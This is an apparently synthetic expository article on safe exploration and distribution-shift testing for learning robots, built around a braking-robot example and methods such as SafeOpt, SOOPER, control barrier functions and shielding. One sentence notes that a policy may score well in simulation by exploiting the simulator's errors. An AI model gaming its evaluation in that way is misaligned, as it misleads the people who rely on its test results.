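# Safe Exploration and Distribution-Shift Testing for Robots

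## What it means to explore safely and to be tested under changed conditions

Robots that learn from experience raise two safety problems. While learning, a robot has to try actions whose results nobody can fully predict, and some of those results do harm. Once it has learned, it works in places that differ from where it learned, and behavior that was safe in the old place may be dangerous in the new one. Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions to learn from them while keeping harm during learning within a stated limit. Distribution shift means a difference between the conditions in which a robot is trained or tested and the conditions it meets in use.

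### A robot on an unknown floor

Suppose a mobile robot carries goods around a building at up to 2 m/s. Full braking slows it at 2 m/s² on a dry floor and 1.5 m/s² on a wet one, and the robot has no information about which floor it is on. Its stopping distance from speed v with deceleration a is v²/(2a), so from top speed it needs 1 m on the dry floor and 1.33 m on the wet one. If a pallet is exactly 1 m away when the brakes engage, the robot stops just as it reaches the pallet on the dry floor but hits it at 1 m/s on the wet one. To stop within 1 m on either floor, it must travel at about 1.73 m/s or less.

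Installers of real robots use the same relationship. *Test braking distance*, a guide from the mobile robot maker MiR, warns that doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance and that a slippery floor lengthens it further. *AnyUser* (2026), on a system for domestic robots, adds the distance a robot covers before its brakes respond and a margin for sensor error. At top speed, a response delay of 0.1 s would add 20 cm to the stopping distance of the robot in the example. The example leaves out both the delay and the margin, so its distances are somewhat too short.

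The unknown floor is also realistic, since operators rarely know a floor's friction in advance and it changes with flooring material, cleaning and contamination, as Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*. They drove a wheeled robot over five surfaces, repeatedly reversing direction to make the wheels slip, and compared the speed of the wheels with the speed of the body. The body lagged longest on soap and least on carpet. A classifier identified the surface from the frequency pattern of the slip with 97.1% accuracy, averaged over the five surfaces. Motion-capture cameras, which most warehouses lack, helped to measure the robot's true speed. The method also depends on skidding, so a robot that avoids every skid can't get this information about the floor.

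A robot's *state* is everything about it and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its position, its speed, its distance to the pallet and the floor's grip. The robot's sensors usually reveal only part of the state. An *action* is a command, such as "brake fully". A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to its next action. *Reward* is a number that measures progress on the task, such as deliveries completed, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase total reward. *Cost* is a separate number that measures harm, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It is kept separate because if collisions only reduced the reward, enough quick deliveries could offset one. A *rollout* is one complete run of a policy on a task, real or simulated.

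Learning produces a series of policies, π₁, π₂, …, πₙ, and only the last is deployed. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, use this to distinguish safe exploration from ordinary safety. A limit on the cost of πₙ alone ignores harm during training, such as forty collisions by a robot that eventually learns to brake perfectly. They therefore try to keep the sum C(π₁) + C(π₂) + … + C(πₙ) low, where C is a policy's expected cost, while still ending with a policy that earns high reward. They also want to avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally cause a disaster.

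### Why a learner has to take chances

The length of the robot's next hard stop is uncertain for two reasons. Dust and tyre temperature make stops differ even on the same floor, and this randomness remains however many stops the robot has made. The robot also lacks data about which floor it is on. Uncertainty from lack of data is called *epistemic uncertainty*, and more experience can reduce it.

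But the robot needs the right experience. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training data come from one region, where a hidden fact doesn't affect the outcomes. In another region, the same fact determines them. He proves that no amount of data from the first region reduces the uncertainty about the second, and that a single observation from the second removes it. The robot can be in the same position. If it always brakes gently, at 0.5 m/s², it stops from 1 m/s in 1 m on either floor because both have more than enough grip, so it learns no more about the floor from ten thousand gentle stops than from ten.

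So a learner must repeatedly choose between the action it currently estimates is best and another action that would improve its estimates, which researchers call the exploration-exploitation problem. On a dry floor, a robot that settles for 1.73 m/s takes 58 seconds to cover each 100 m instead of 50, for as long as it works there. Testing one hard stop would have taken a few seconds. A common method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time, which does no lasting damage in a video game.

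That recipe relies on the learner being able to try again. The learner finds out what to avoid by getting bad results, and later successes are supposed to make up for them. But a person's crushed foot does not heal when the next rollout begins, and a robot that has driven down a stairwell cannot start another. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) compares safe exploration to a new driver cautiously testing how a car handles, where uncertainty is acceptable as long as the possible harm stays bounded and recoverable.

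How much harm a trial risks depends a good deal on where and how the robot makes it. A hard stop from 2 m/s with five metres of empty floor ahead risks little except tyre wear. A hard stop from 0.5 m/s needs almost no room, but in this example it reveals less about whether the floor is wet, since the robot stops in 6.3 cm on the dry floor and 8.3 cm on the wet one. Suppose that stopping distances vary randomly in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 cm. One slow stop would then point to the wrong floor about 36% of the time, and the average of twenty would still do so about 6% of the time. From 2 m/s, the stopping distances on the two floors differ by 33 cm, so with the same scatter a single stop is enough to tell them apart.

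### When conditions change

Most changes that a working robot encounters fall into four kinds. Its surroundings may look different because someone has moved a camera or replaced the lights. The physics may change, as when a cleaner mops the corridor and the robot's braking deceleration drops from 2 m/s² to 1.5 m/s². The task may change from carrying crates to carrying trays of glasses, which can't withstand a hard stop. People may also change their behaviour, as when staff who used to wait for the robot start stepping in front of it once they trust its brakes.

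Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) give a more formal list in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They divide each step of interaction into five parts: the starting state, what the robot observes, how it carries out its policy, how the world responds, and how reward arises. A shift is a change in at least one of these, either between training and use or during use. New lighting changes what the robot observes, and a wet floor changes how the world responds. In published benchmarks and in their own small experiments, the ranking of learning methods depended on which part had changed, and no method was best in every case. A claim that a robot is "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little unless its makers specify the shift.

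A change of appearance can matter even if the physics stays the same. *SEVI* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning on real robots, includes a safety critic, a network that predicts danger from what the robot observes. Its developers tested the critic separately on altered scenes, keeping the task and the definition of safety fixed. In a task with a USB cable, they added distracting objects and varied the cable. A person would call this the same job, but the network's internal representations of these scenes were far from those of its training scenes. They lay more than 8.5 units from the average of familiar scenes, on a scale that allows for normal variation, while familiar scenes lay about 1.2 units away.

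Moving a robot from simulation to the physical world also changes the conditions it faces. Developers like to train robots in simulation because they can stage a slip 1,000 times and a simulated fall damages no hardware, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) observes in *Physical AI*. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the physical world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the mismatch between the two environments, which they call the reality gap, from the resulting difference in a policy's performance. They trace the mismatch to many sources, including friction that varies across a floor, batteries that weaken under load, and simulated people who follow preset motions.

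A simulator that sets the braking robot's deceleration to 2 m/s² on every floor has the same error on a wet floor however the robot drives. But a policy that drives at 2 m/s will overshoot its simulated stopping point by 33 cm, while one that drives at 0.5 m/s will overshoot by 2 cm. The same simulator can therefore be good enough for a slow policy and dangerous for a fast one. Training can make this worse, because a policy may score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors.

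### Two early papers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration and distributional shift among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. It groups the two because both can cause harm even when the designer has specified the right objective, through faults in what the system has learned so far. Its running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Strategies it learned in the office might be dangerous on a factory floor, and harsh cleaning materials that suit a factory could do a lot of damage in an office.

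"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" criticises common exploration methods for making no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. Engineers could hard-code a rule against each known catastrophe, which works for a model helicopter near the ground but becomes unworkable as the list of possible catastrophes grows. For distribution shift, the paper argues that a system should often perform well in new conditions and should recognise when it is performing badly. The second requirement is meant to prevent silent failures. For example, if a robot uses a learned visual check to decide whether a route is clear, unfamiliar surroundings can break the check without any warning.

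A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned both problems into tests on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In the safe-exploration test, an agent must cross an island to reach a goal without entering the water, which destroys it. The agent is told its distance to the nearest water at every step, and it should avoid the water from the first attempt onwards. A2C and Rainbow, two well-known learning algorithms of the time, both learned the route, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. In the shift test, an agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and then the experimenters move the bridge by one cell. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, and each step lost one point. After a million steps of training, Rainbow averaged −72.5 on the altered map and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into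 the same wall until time ran out.

Both results were predictable, because the algorithms had no way to use the distance to the water as a constraint and had trained with the bridge in only one position. The tests show that ordinary reinforcement learning does not solve these problems by accident, but they do not show that the problems are hard. Leike and colleagues also warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists, which is equally true of tests on real robots.

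Both papers are now part of the subject's history, but later work still pairs safe exploration with testing under changed conditions. *SEVI* tests for distribution shift on physical robots, and *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey of robots whose tasks involve physical contact, still calls for safety during both exploration and execution.

### How exploring creates a shift

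Leike and colleagues put the water and the moved bridge in separate worlds, but on a real robot the two problems occur together. Suppose the braking robot has made hard stops on a dry floor from 0.5 m/s and 1 m/s, and measured stopping distances of 6 cm and 25 cm. A straight line through those two points predicts a stop of about 63 cm from 2 m/s, where the true distance is 1 m. The floor and sensors are unchanged, but driving faster has taken the robot outside its own data, and the estimate it would use to judge whether the faster drive is safe is wrong at that speed.

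According to Mani and colleagues, the basic difficulty of early training is that the learner inevitably visits states it has little data about, where its predictions are unreliable and some of the resulting errors are irreversible. Staying in familiar states only postpones this difficulty. According to *Physical AI*, a robot that keeps succeeding in familiar regions may collect more data without extending the limits of its competence.

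Wibowo and colleagues would object to calling this a shift. When a learned policy moves away from its data, they consider that an effect of learning, and they use "shift" only when some part of the process that generates the data changes. The broader usage seems more helpful for safety, because the robot's predictions fail in either case. But their distinction matters in practice, because the robot can control how far it drives beyond its data and can't control the cleaner with the mop. For example, it can speed up from 1 m/s to 1.1 m/s instead of to 2 m/s.

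Researchers have four main proposals for how a robot should act when it is unsure. It can explore only where its data already show that exploring is safe. It can learn with a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to harm. It can keep its expected penalty for unsafe behavior below a limit, as in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and make most of its mistakes in simulation. Finally, it can stop or ask a person for help when its uncertainty grows too large. There are also two approaches to testing. Some testers choose particular changes, such as a wet floor or a dim corridor, and measure how often the robot fails under each. Others search for the worst conditions within a stated distance of the expected ones and require acceptable performance even there, a property called distributional robustness.

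## Exploring only where safety has been shown

On the strictest view, a learning robot must never take an unsafe action, because in robotics "even a single unsafe action may cause system failure" (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, 2016). The robot therefore starts in a small *safe set*, which contains the states, actions or settings that are already known to be safe and from which it can stay safe. It gathers data only inside this set, and the set grows as the data show that some neighbouring states or settings are safe too.

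People often learn by exploring only where they know it is safe, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. A novice flying a model helicopter first lifts it barely off the ground and puts it down again. For a long time the novice stays low enough that the helicopter would land safely if the motor stopped.

### Being able to get back

Moldovan and Abbeel also mention a skier who avoids a valley because no lift leads out of it. The slope and the valley are harmless, but a skier who went down would be stuck. They base their definition of safety on avoiding this kind of trap. The efficiency proofs for most exploration methods assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so that it can undo every mistake. A helicopter crash violates that assumption, so the proofs no longer apply.

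In their definition, someone may recall the robot at a random moment. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy that brings the robot back to its starting state, from wherever it is when recalled, with probability at least δ. The probability covers both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about the world. They don't require δ = 1, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the robot.

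Some simpler definitions fail. It isn't enough for a way back to exist in every world the robot considers possible, because the robot may not know which way to turn. For example, the exit might be on the left in one world and on the right in the other, with a wrong turn ending in a stairwell. Averaging the possible worlds into one also fails. Suppose the robot has an even chance of being able to climb a certain ramp. In the averaged world, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying almost certainly gets home, but in reality it has a 50% chance of being stuck at the bottom permanently.

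A planner also cannot simply ban dangerous states, because whether a robot meets a given safety level depends on its whole policy rather than on any single state. If each crossing of a loose floor plate carries a 1% risk of getting stuck, a policy that crosses once satisfies δ = 0.98, but one that crosses ten times has only about a 90% chance of getting the robot home.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is *NP-hard* in general, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with a map of passages, each open only if some yes-or-no fact about the world is true. The robot has any chance of getting home exactly when some combination of facts satisfies a long logical formula, and deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard hard problem called 3SAT.

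The method therefore solves a stricter problem. It still uses the averaged world, but subtracts a penalty for every action whose outcome is uncertain, and the result provably never overstates the chance of getting back. The planner first finds the best return policy, then the most informative outward policy that keeps the penalised return probability above δ. The penalty makes the method overly cautious, and in one small grid world it overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

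They tested it on a simulated Mars rover, using real height data for an area of 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so a crater could trap it. With no safety requirement, it soon got stuck in one, after reducing the entropy of its height map (a measure of the map's uncertainty) by 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 at δ = 0.98 and 35,975 at δ = 0.70. A safety requirement can therefore help a robot explore more, at least where careless exploration ends early. A constraint based on the plain averaged world, without the penalties, did as badly as having no constraint.

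On a 50-by-100 grid, planning took about 6 seconds per step at δ = 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds without the requirement. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this almost as efficient as ordinary planning, while Turchetta and colleagues call the approach computationally demanding even for small problems. Six seconds matters little for a rover whose instructions take 16.6 minutes to arrive, but a warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s travels 12 m in that time.

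### Carrying safety from one setting to the next

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) studied an easier problem in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, chooses one setting at a time, such as a speed or a motor gain, and observes a noisy score, which must stay above a threshold h in every trial. The problem is easier because a trial doesn't change which settings are available next, so the robot never has to find its way back.

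SafeOpt needs three things at the outset. One is a "seed", at least one setting already known to be safe. Another is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that treats the unknown score as a smooth curve. After a few trials it gives a best estimate of the score at every setting, with an error band that is narrow near the tried settings and wide far from them. The last is a smoothness limit L, known to mathematicians as a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the score can change from one setting to the next. Each round then has four steps:

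1. The Gaussian process computes a lower and an upper bound on the score at every setting. The bounds only ever tighten.
2. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some safe setting x has a lower bound high enough to cover the distance between them, that is, if lower bound(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Within the safe set, the algorithm marks the settings that might turn out to be the best, and those that might certify new settings if a trial went well.
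4. The robot tries whichever marked setting has the widest error band.

Suppose the braking robot starts to brake on a dry floor, 1 m from a barrier, and its safety score is the distance left to the barrier once it stops. The threshold is zero. The true score at speed v is 1 − v²/4 metres, but the robot isn't given this formula. At 1.0 m/s the true score is 0.75 m, and trials have given a lower bound of 0.70 m. With L = 1 m per m/s, driving 0.1 m/s faster reduces the score by at most 0.1 m, so the lower bound of 0.70 m certifies every speed up to 1.70 m/s. A trial at 1.70 m/s, where the true score is 0.28 m and the lower bound is 0.23 m, then certifies speeds up to 1.93 m/s.

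After that the steps shrink. If the lower bound stays 5 cm below the true value, the process stalls near 1.95 m/s, just short of the true limit of 2 m/s. Repeating trials at the same speed narrows the error band and lets the robot get closer to the limit.

Safety depends on the value of L. The slope of the true curve is v/2, so L = 1 is correct up to 2 m/s. If the engineers wrongly take L as 0.5, the first step certifies 2.4 m/s as safe. A robot with motors strong enough to reach that speed would need 1.44 m to stop, and it would hit the barrier at about 1.3 m/s. The crash would come entirely from the wrong value of L, since the Gaussian process was right about the trials at 1.0 m/s.

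The original SafeOpt algorithm of Sui and colleagues uses one score for both safety and performance, which doesn't suit this robot because its best speed would then be zero. Later versions score the two separately, so the robot can seek the fastest speed that keeps the spare distance positive.

Sui and colleagues prove that if the assumptions hold, with high probability every trial is safe and SafeOpt comes arbitrarily close to the best setting it can safely reach. This may not be the best setting overall. If a band of unsafe settings separates the seed from a better region, SafeOpt will never cross it, and neither could any other method that had to stay safe with the same knowledge.

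They also tested whether deliberately enlarging the safe set helps, by comparing SafeOpt with a variant that certifies settings in the same way but always tries the most promising one. On random test functions, the variant sometimes got stuck because it skipped less promising settings at the edge of the safe set that would have allowed it to certify better ones. They then ran both methods, and a third without any safety rule, on recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries, where a poor choice of electrodes can be painful. The third method soon chose settings below the threshold, while the other two safely explored a large part of the reachable settings.

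The same algorithm, SafeOpt, tuned the flight controller of a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) started the algorithm with a controller that flew safely but poorly. SafeOpt then tried only controller parameters whose performance would, with high probability, stay above a safe level. It improved the controller quickly and without human help. Engineers usually tune these controllers by hand, at some risk to the drone. The task was small, with only a few parameters to tune and a fresh start for each trial.

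The proof needs a very wide error band. The band's half-width in standard deviations is the square root of 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where B bounds the complexity of the score, γ measures how much t trials can reveal, and δ is now the allowed chance of failure. For ten trials, γ = 1 and δ = 5%, the half-width is more than 200 standard deviations, and a robot using such a band would hardly ever certify anything new. Practitioners therefore use a small fixed multiple of the standard deviation. This is reasonable, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

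### When the robot has to travel, and slips

Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, again accounts for how a robot travels between places. It uses a Gaussian process and a smoothness limit to judge whether places the robot hasn't visited are safe. It needs only some initially safe states, not a backup policy known to be safe. But Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) say in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* that SafeMDP and its successor, GoOSE, don't properly account for chance in how the robot moves. For example, a robot on a wet floor may aim for a safe spot and slide into an unsafe one.

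Shinde and colleagues add a state to the safe set only if it passes three tests. The state must be safe. The robot must be able to return from it to the old safe set despite random slips. Every state the robot might reach by accident on the way to the new state must also pass the first two tests. To check that the robot can return, the algorithm looks for states from which some action has a chance of bringing the robot closer to home and no chance of taking it out of the set. On a finite grid, a robot that keeps choosing such actions eventually gets home with probability 1.

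They tested this in simulation with severe slipping. The robot went where it intended only 35% of the time and otherwise landed on one of two diagonal squares. With the new method, it reached the goal in all 80 trials, over eight maps, without a violation. GoOSE, which they had modified to check the next intended square before moving, reached the goal in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%. However, the new method was given the exact probabilities of slipping, which a robot would not have on an unfamiliar floor.

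In continuous space, the results were weaker but still much better than the baseline's. To keep the calculation manageable, Shinde and colleagues dropped the return test, so the robot can get stuck. Each row covers 425 simulated runs. "Relaxed" means the method narrows its error band by 1% whenever it finds nothing new to explore, to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations.

| Method | Reached the goal | Entered an unsafe state |
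|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| GoOSE, relaxed | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% |

A violation rate of 6.8% means 29 violations in 425 runs, far from "not even once". Relaxing the band raised the success rate by 18 percentage points and the violation rate by 3. At the floor of 1.45, a state that barely qualifies has about a 7% chance of being unsafe even if the Gaussian process is exactly right.

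The same method can treat unknown objects as a source of randomness. In simulation, an arm had to push past bottles that looked identical but differed in weight and balance, without tipping any of them too far. It succeeded in 82% of 55 trials and tipped a bottle too far in 4%, while the baseline succeeded in 36% and tipped a bottle too far in 51%. When the designers set the method to assume more randomness, it never tipped a bottle too far, but its success rate fell to 76%. In a hardware test, an arm with a spatula reached the far side of a table past Pringles cans weighted with rocks and foam. It kept every can within the tipping limit in both an easy and a hard layout, while an arm that moved straight toward the goal knocked cans over. The hardware test shows that the method can run on a real arm, but it is too small to give a failure rate.

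### How far a safe explorer can get

In the braking example, the robot stalled at 1.95 m/s because its knowledge and its safe set had stopped improving each other. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) defines this stalling point as the goal of exploration. The paper's *uncertain model* lists, for each state and action, every next state that the robot can't yet rule out. Its *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs that keeps the robot inside the set whichever of the listed outcomes occurs. A better model permits a larger zone, where the robot can collect data to improve the model further. Exploration is complete at the equilibrium, when neither the model nor the zone can be improved given the other.

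Their algorithm alternates between finding the largest zone that is safe under the current model and collecting data throughout that zone to refine the model. It refines the model by deleting every outcome that contradicts the data or would break the smoothness limit. The zone never shrinks and the model never gets vaguer. Finding every outcome that can be deleted is again computationally hard, so in practice the algorithm deletes only those that fail a simpler check.

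The argument also shows why all these methods need something like L. Suppose the robot has already found the largest safe set its model allows. To enlarge that set, the robot must rule out some outcome outside it, but may collect data only inside it. The robot can use this data to infer something about the outside only if the world changes smoothly enough to connect the two. Without such an assumption, the safe set can never grow, however much data the robot gathers.

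How much the robot can explore depends sharply on L. In a simulated task with a cart on a line, where the true value is 1.73, the algorithm found all of the largest possible zone with L set to 1.73 or 1.90, but only about 1% of it with L set to 2.00. The drop is probably so sudden because positions and speeds in this task are whole numbers, so a small change in L can add a new ring of possible outcomes. The starting knowledge mattered just as much. The algorithm found the whole zone when it began with exact knowledge of the cart's motion within a radius of 2 around its resting point, but less than 0.5% of it when that radius was 1.

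There were no violations in any of the three tasks, all of which were small simulations without random motion. The algorithm found 96% of the largest possible zone on a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, but only 52% on a pendulum. Yang and colleagues concede that the algorithm goes through every combination of state and action, which may be unworkable for robots with many joints. They suggest using neural networks to avoid this but did not test them.

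### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which does use neural networks and has worked on a fast real vehicle. It starts from a *fallback policy*, a cautious policy that its designers trust to be safe, rather than from a safe set of states. For the braking robot, the fallback could be to drive at no more than 1 m/s. The robot tries a bolder policy and hands control to the fallback before the bolder one can exceed a safety budget.

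The budget d is a limit on the expected total cost of a run, as in a constrained Markov decision process. To predict cost, the robot learns a *world model*, which predicts the outcomes of given actions. The robot keeps all plausible models, meaning those whose predictions stay within a stated error band around the best estimate. The band represents epistemic uncertainty, so it narrows as data come in.

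Calculating the fallback policy's cost under the worst model in the set is too hard, so SOOPER uses a pessimistic cost estimate instead. It starts from the best-estimate model and adds a penalty to the cost wherever that model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues prove that if the penalty is large enough, this estimate is at least as high as the worst-case cost.

At each step, the robot adds the cost incurred so far in this run to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy. If the total is below d, it takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy.

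Suppose the limit is 0.10 expected collisions per run. The bold policy proposes 1.8 m/s. The model predicts 0.02 collisions and the uncertainty penalty adds 0.05, so the total of 0.07 is within the limit and the robot speeds up. At 1.95 m/s, the prediction is 0.03 and the penalty is 0.09, so the total of 0.12 exceeds the limit and the fallback takes over. After more runs at nearby speeds, the penalty at 1.95 m/s drops to 0.04. The robot may then drive that fast too, and it needs the same fallback less often.

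The bold policy learns inside the world model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated run ends when the fallback would take over on the real robot. The policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can safely earn more by itself. It also receives a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, which leads the real robot to collect data that will shrink the band. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train the policy because ending the run replaces the safety limit.

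Two theorems support the design. The first states that, with high probability, the policy used in every training run keeps its expected cost within the budget. The second states that total *regret*, the reward the robot loses during training compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the average loss per run shrinks towards zero. Earlier methods often began with a phase that ignored the task and only enlarged the safe set. They guaranteed the quality of the final policy, but the robot could perform arbitrarily badly at the task during training.

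Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods, all starting from the same cautious policy. SAILR also ends training runs when a backup policy intervenes, but its guarantee depends on interventions becoming rare, and its developers give no conditions under which they do. CRPO and Primal-Dual are standard solvers for constrained problems and do not guarantee safety during training. In five simulated tasks, the starting policy had been trained under different physics from the test. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training in all five, and it matched or beat every other method that also did so. It also stayed within budget when it learned from small greyscale images, and when its starting policy was trained on two million recorded steps instead of in a simulator.

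The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller issued 60 commands a second, and both the steering and the position measurements lagged. The starting policy came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions with different random seeds, training roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and kept the cost within the limit throughout. This is good evidence that the method can work despite real delays and noise. It doesn't confirm the theorems directly, because the practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, which may agree even when they are wrong.

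Even if the theorems apply in full, they bound *expected* cost, which is a weaker guarantee than never entering a bad state. A budget of 0.10 collisions per run allows a collision in one run out of ten, throughout training. Setting the budget to zero doesn't help, because the robot would never leave its fallback policy, since no total can be less than zero. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability limits on particular states as future work, along with robots that learn from one continuous run without resets. Someone who holds the strict view could accept SOOPER for a model car driving among tyres, but not for a robot moving around people's feet.

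### What has to be known beforehand

Critics object that this approach assumes knowledge a robot in a new place doesn't have. SafeOpt needs a safe seed, a bound on the noise, and the value of L. SOOPER's proofs require a safe fallback policy, random noise of a known kind, and known smoothness limits for the physics, the reward and the cost. Safe Stochastic Explorer requires knowledge of how the robot slips. If engineers knew all this about the floor, they might not need the robot to explore it. Yang and colleagues' own argument shows that even a cleverer algorithm would need some assumption of this kind.

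Defenders reply that simulators and old data can supply what is missing. A cautious policy can come from a simulator, as it did for the race car, if someone can bound the simulator's error. Yang and colleagues suggest simulating a range of masses and frictions wide enough to include the true ones, and estimating L from recorded data by measuring the steepest changes in many random samples. Like Shinde and colleagues, they add that the assumptions needn't be accurate as long as they err on the side of caution, though the robot then achieves less.

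This reply is convincing for the starting policy. At 1 m/s the robot can stop within 1 m on both the dry and the wet floor, and a simple method is enough to establish that. Finding L is harder. Suppose the braking robot has driven only at speeds up to 1 m/s and estimates L from its own records. The steepest slope in those records is 0.5, the same value of L that led it to hit the barrier. Better statistics can't correct the estimate, because the steeper part of the curve lies at speeds the robot has never tried.

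A simulator can reach those speeds. If it covers every floor from wet to dry, it gives L = 1.33, and the lower bound of 0.70 m at 1.0 m/s certifies only about 1.5 m/s instead of 1.70. The robot learns more slowly, but this value of L is correct on either floor, though it would still be too low for a patch of oil that nobody thought to simulate.

Sui and colleagues point out that SafeOpt can also run without L, using only the Gaussian process's error band. The assumption then lies in the Gaussian process's settings, which determine how quickly the band widens away from the data. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the violations and failed attempts in their continuous tests to poorly chosen settings of this kind.

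## Letting the robot learn behind a separate safety filter

Some engineers put no limits on the learner and instead use a simpler component, the safety filter, to check every action before it reaches the motors. The policy can then be an untrained neural network or a person with a joystick. SOOPER makes a similar check before it hands control to its fallback policy, but that check relies on a model that changes as the robot learns. Engineers usually finish a safety filter before learning starts, and they can analyse it without knowing anything about the policy.

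The filter also has to stay on after training. If it always brakes in time, the robot never collides while learning, so the policy gets little training signal to avoid walls.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A *control barrier function* B gives each state a safety margin, which is positive as long as the robot is safe. For the braking robot, a natural margin is the distance d to the wall minus the stopping distance, so B = d − v²/(2a). In the version that Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, use, the filter permits an action in state s only if

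B(next state) ≥ α × B(s),

where α is at least 0 and less than 1. The margin may lose at most a fraction 1 − α of its value in one control step, so a positive margin can shrink towards zero but never falls below it.

Several actions may meet this condition. The filter therefore solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action u that is nearest to the policy's proposal u₀:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖ subject to B(next state) ≥ α × B(s).

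Suppose the robot is driving at 2 m/s on a dry floor, 1.4 m from a wall, and chooses a new action every 0.1 s. Its margin is 0.4 m. With α = 0.8, at least 0.32 m of margin must remain after the next step. The policy proposes to hold its speed, which would leave only 0.2 m. Full braking would preserve the whole 0.4 m, but the permitted action nearest to the policy's proposal is to brake at about 1.2 m/s². With a lower α, the filter steps in later and brakes harder. With α = 0, the robot could keep its speed for this step.

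If the filter works in continuous time and the motor commands enter the equations of motion linearly, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which a small computer can solve many times a second. The method can also be used on fast vehicles. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports its use on the VISTA F-16 jet. The margin can measure something other than distance. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* describes filters of this kind that keep contact forces within a limit.

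Finding B is the hard part. In every safe state, at least one action must satisfy the condition, and there is no general method for writing down such a function for a complicated robot.

### Finding the point of no return

*Reachability analysis* computes the margin instead of relying on an engineer to design it. The engineer supplies only a function ℓ that is negative wherever harm has already happened. For the braking robot, ℓ can be the distance to the wall. The analysis then solves

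V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state) }.

V(s) is the smallest value ℓ will take from now on if the robot does its best to avoid harm. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid harm. At 2 m/s on a dry floor, 0.9 m from the wall, ℓ is still 0.9 m but V is −0.1 m. The solution also provides the fallback, the action that maximizes V. For the braking robot, V equals the margin B above. Nakamura and colleagues point out that V can serve as a control barrier function more generally.

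An exact solution needs a model of the robot's motion and a grid that covers every state. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 values for each quantity, a state made up of distance and speed needs 10,000 cells, while an arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, needs 10²⁸. For such robots, researchers train a neural network to approximate V, which often works well but comes with no guarantee.

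### Blocking actions that break a written rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a rule in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, an engineer could write, "Always, if a person enters the corridor, drive slowly until the corridor is clear." A program turns the rule into a *shield*. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the learner has chosen and correct it only if it would break the rule.

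*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how the program does this. The program separates what the surroundings determine, such as whether a person appears, from what the robot controls, such as its speed. It then looks for a way to choose the robot's actions that satisfies the rule whatever happens around the robot. The program has to look ahead, because speeding up two cells from a wall may break no rule now but leave the robot no allowed action in the next cell.

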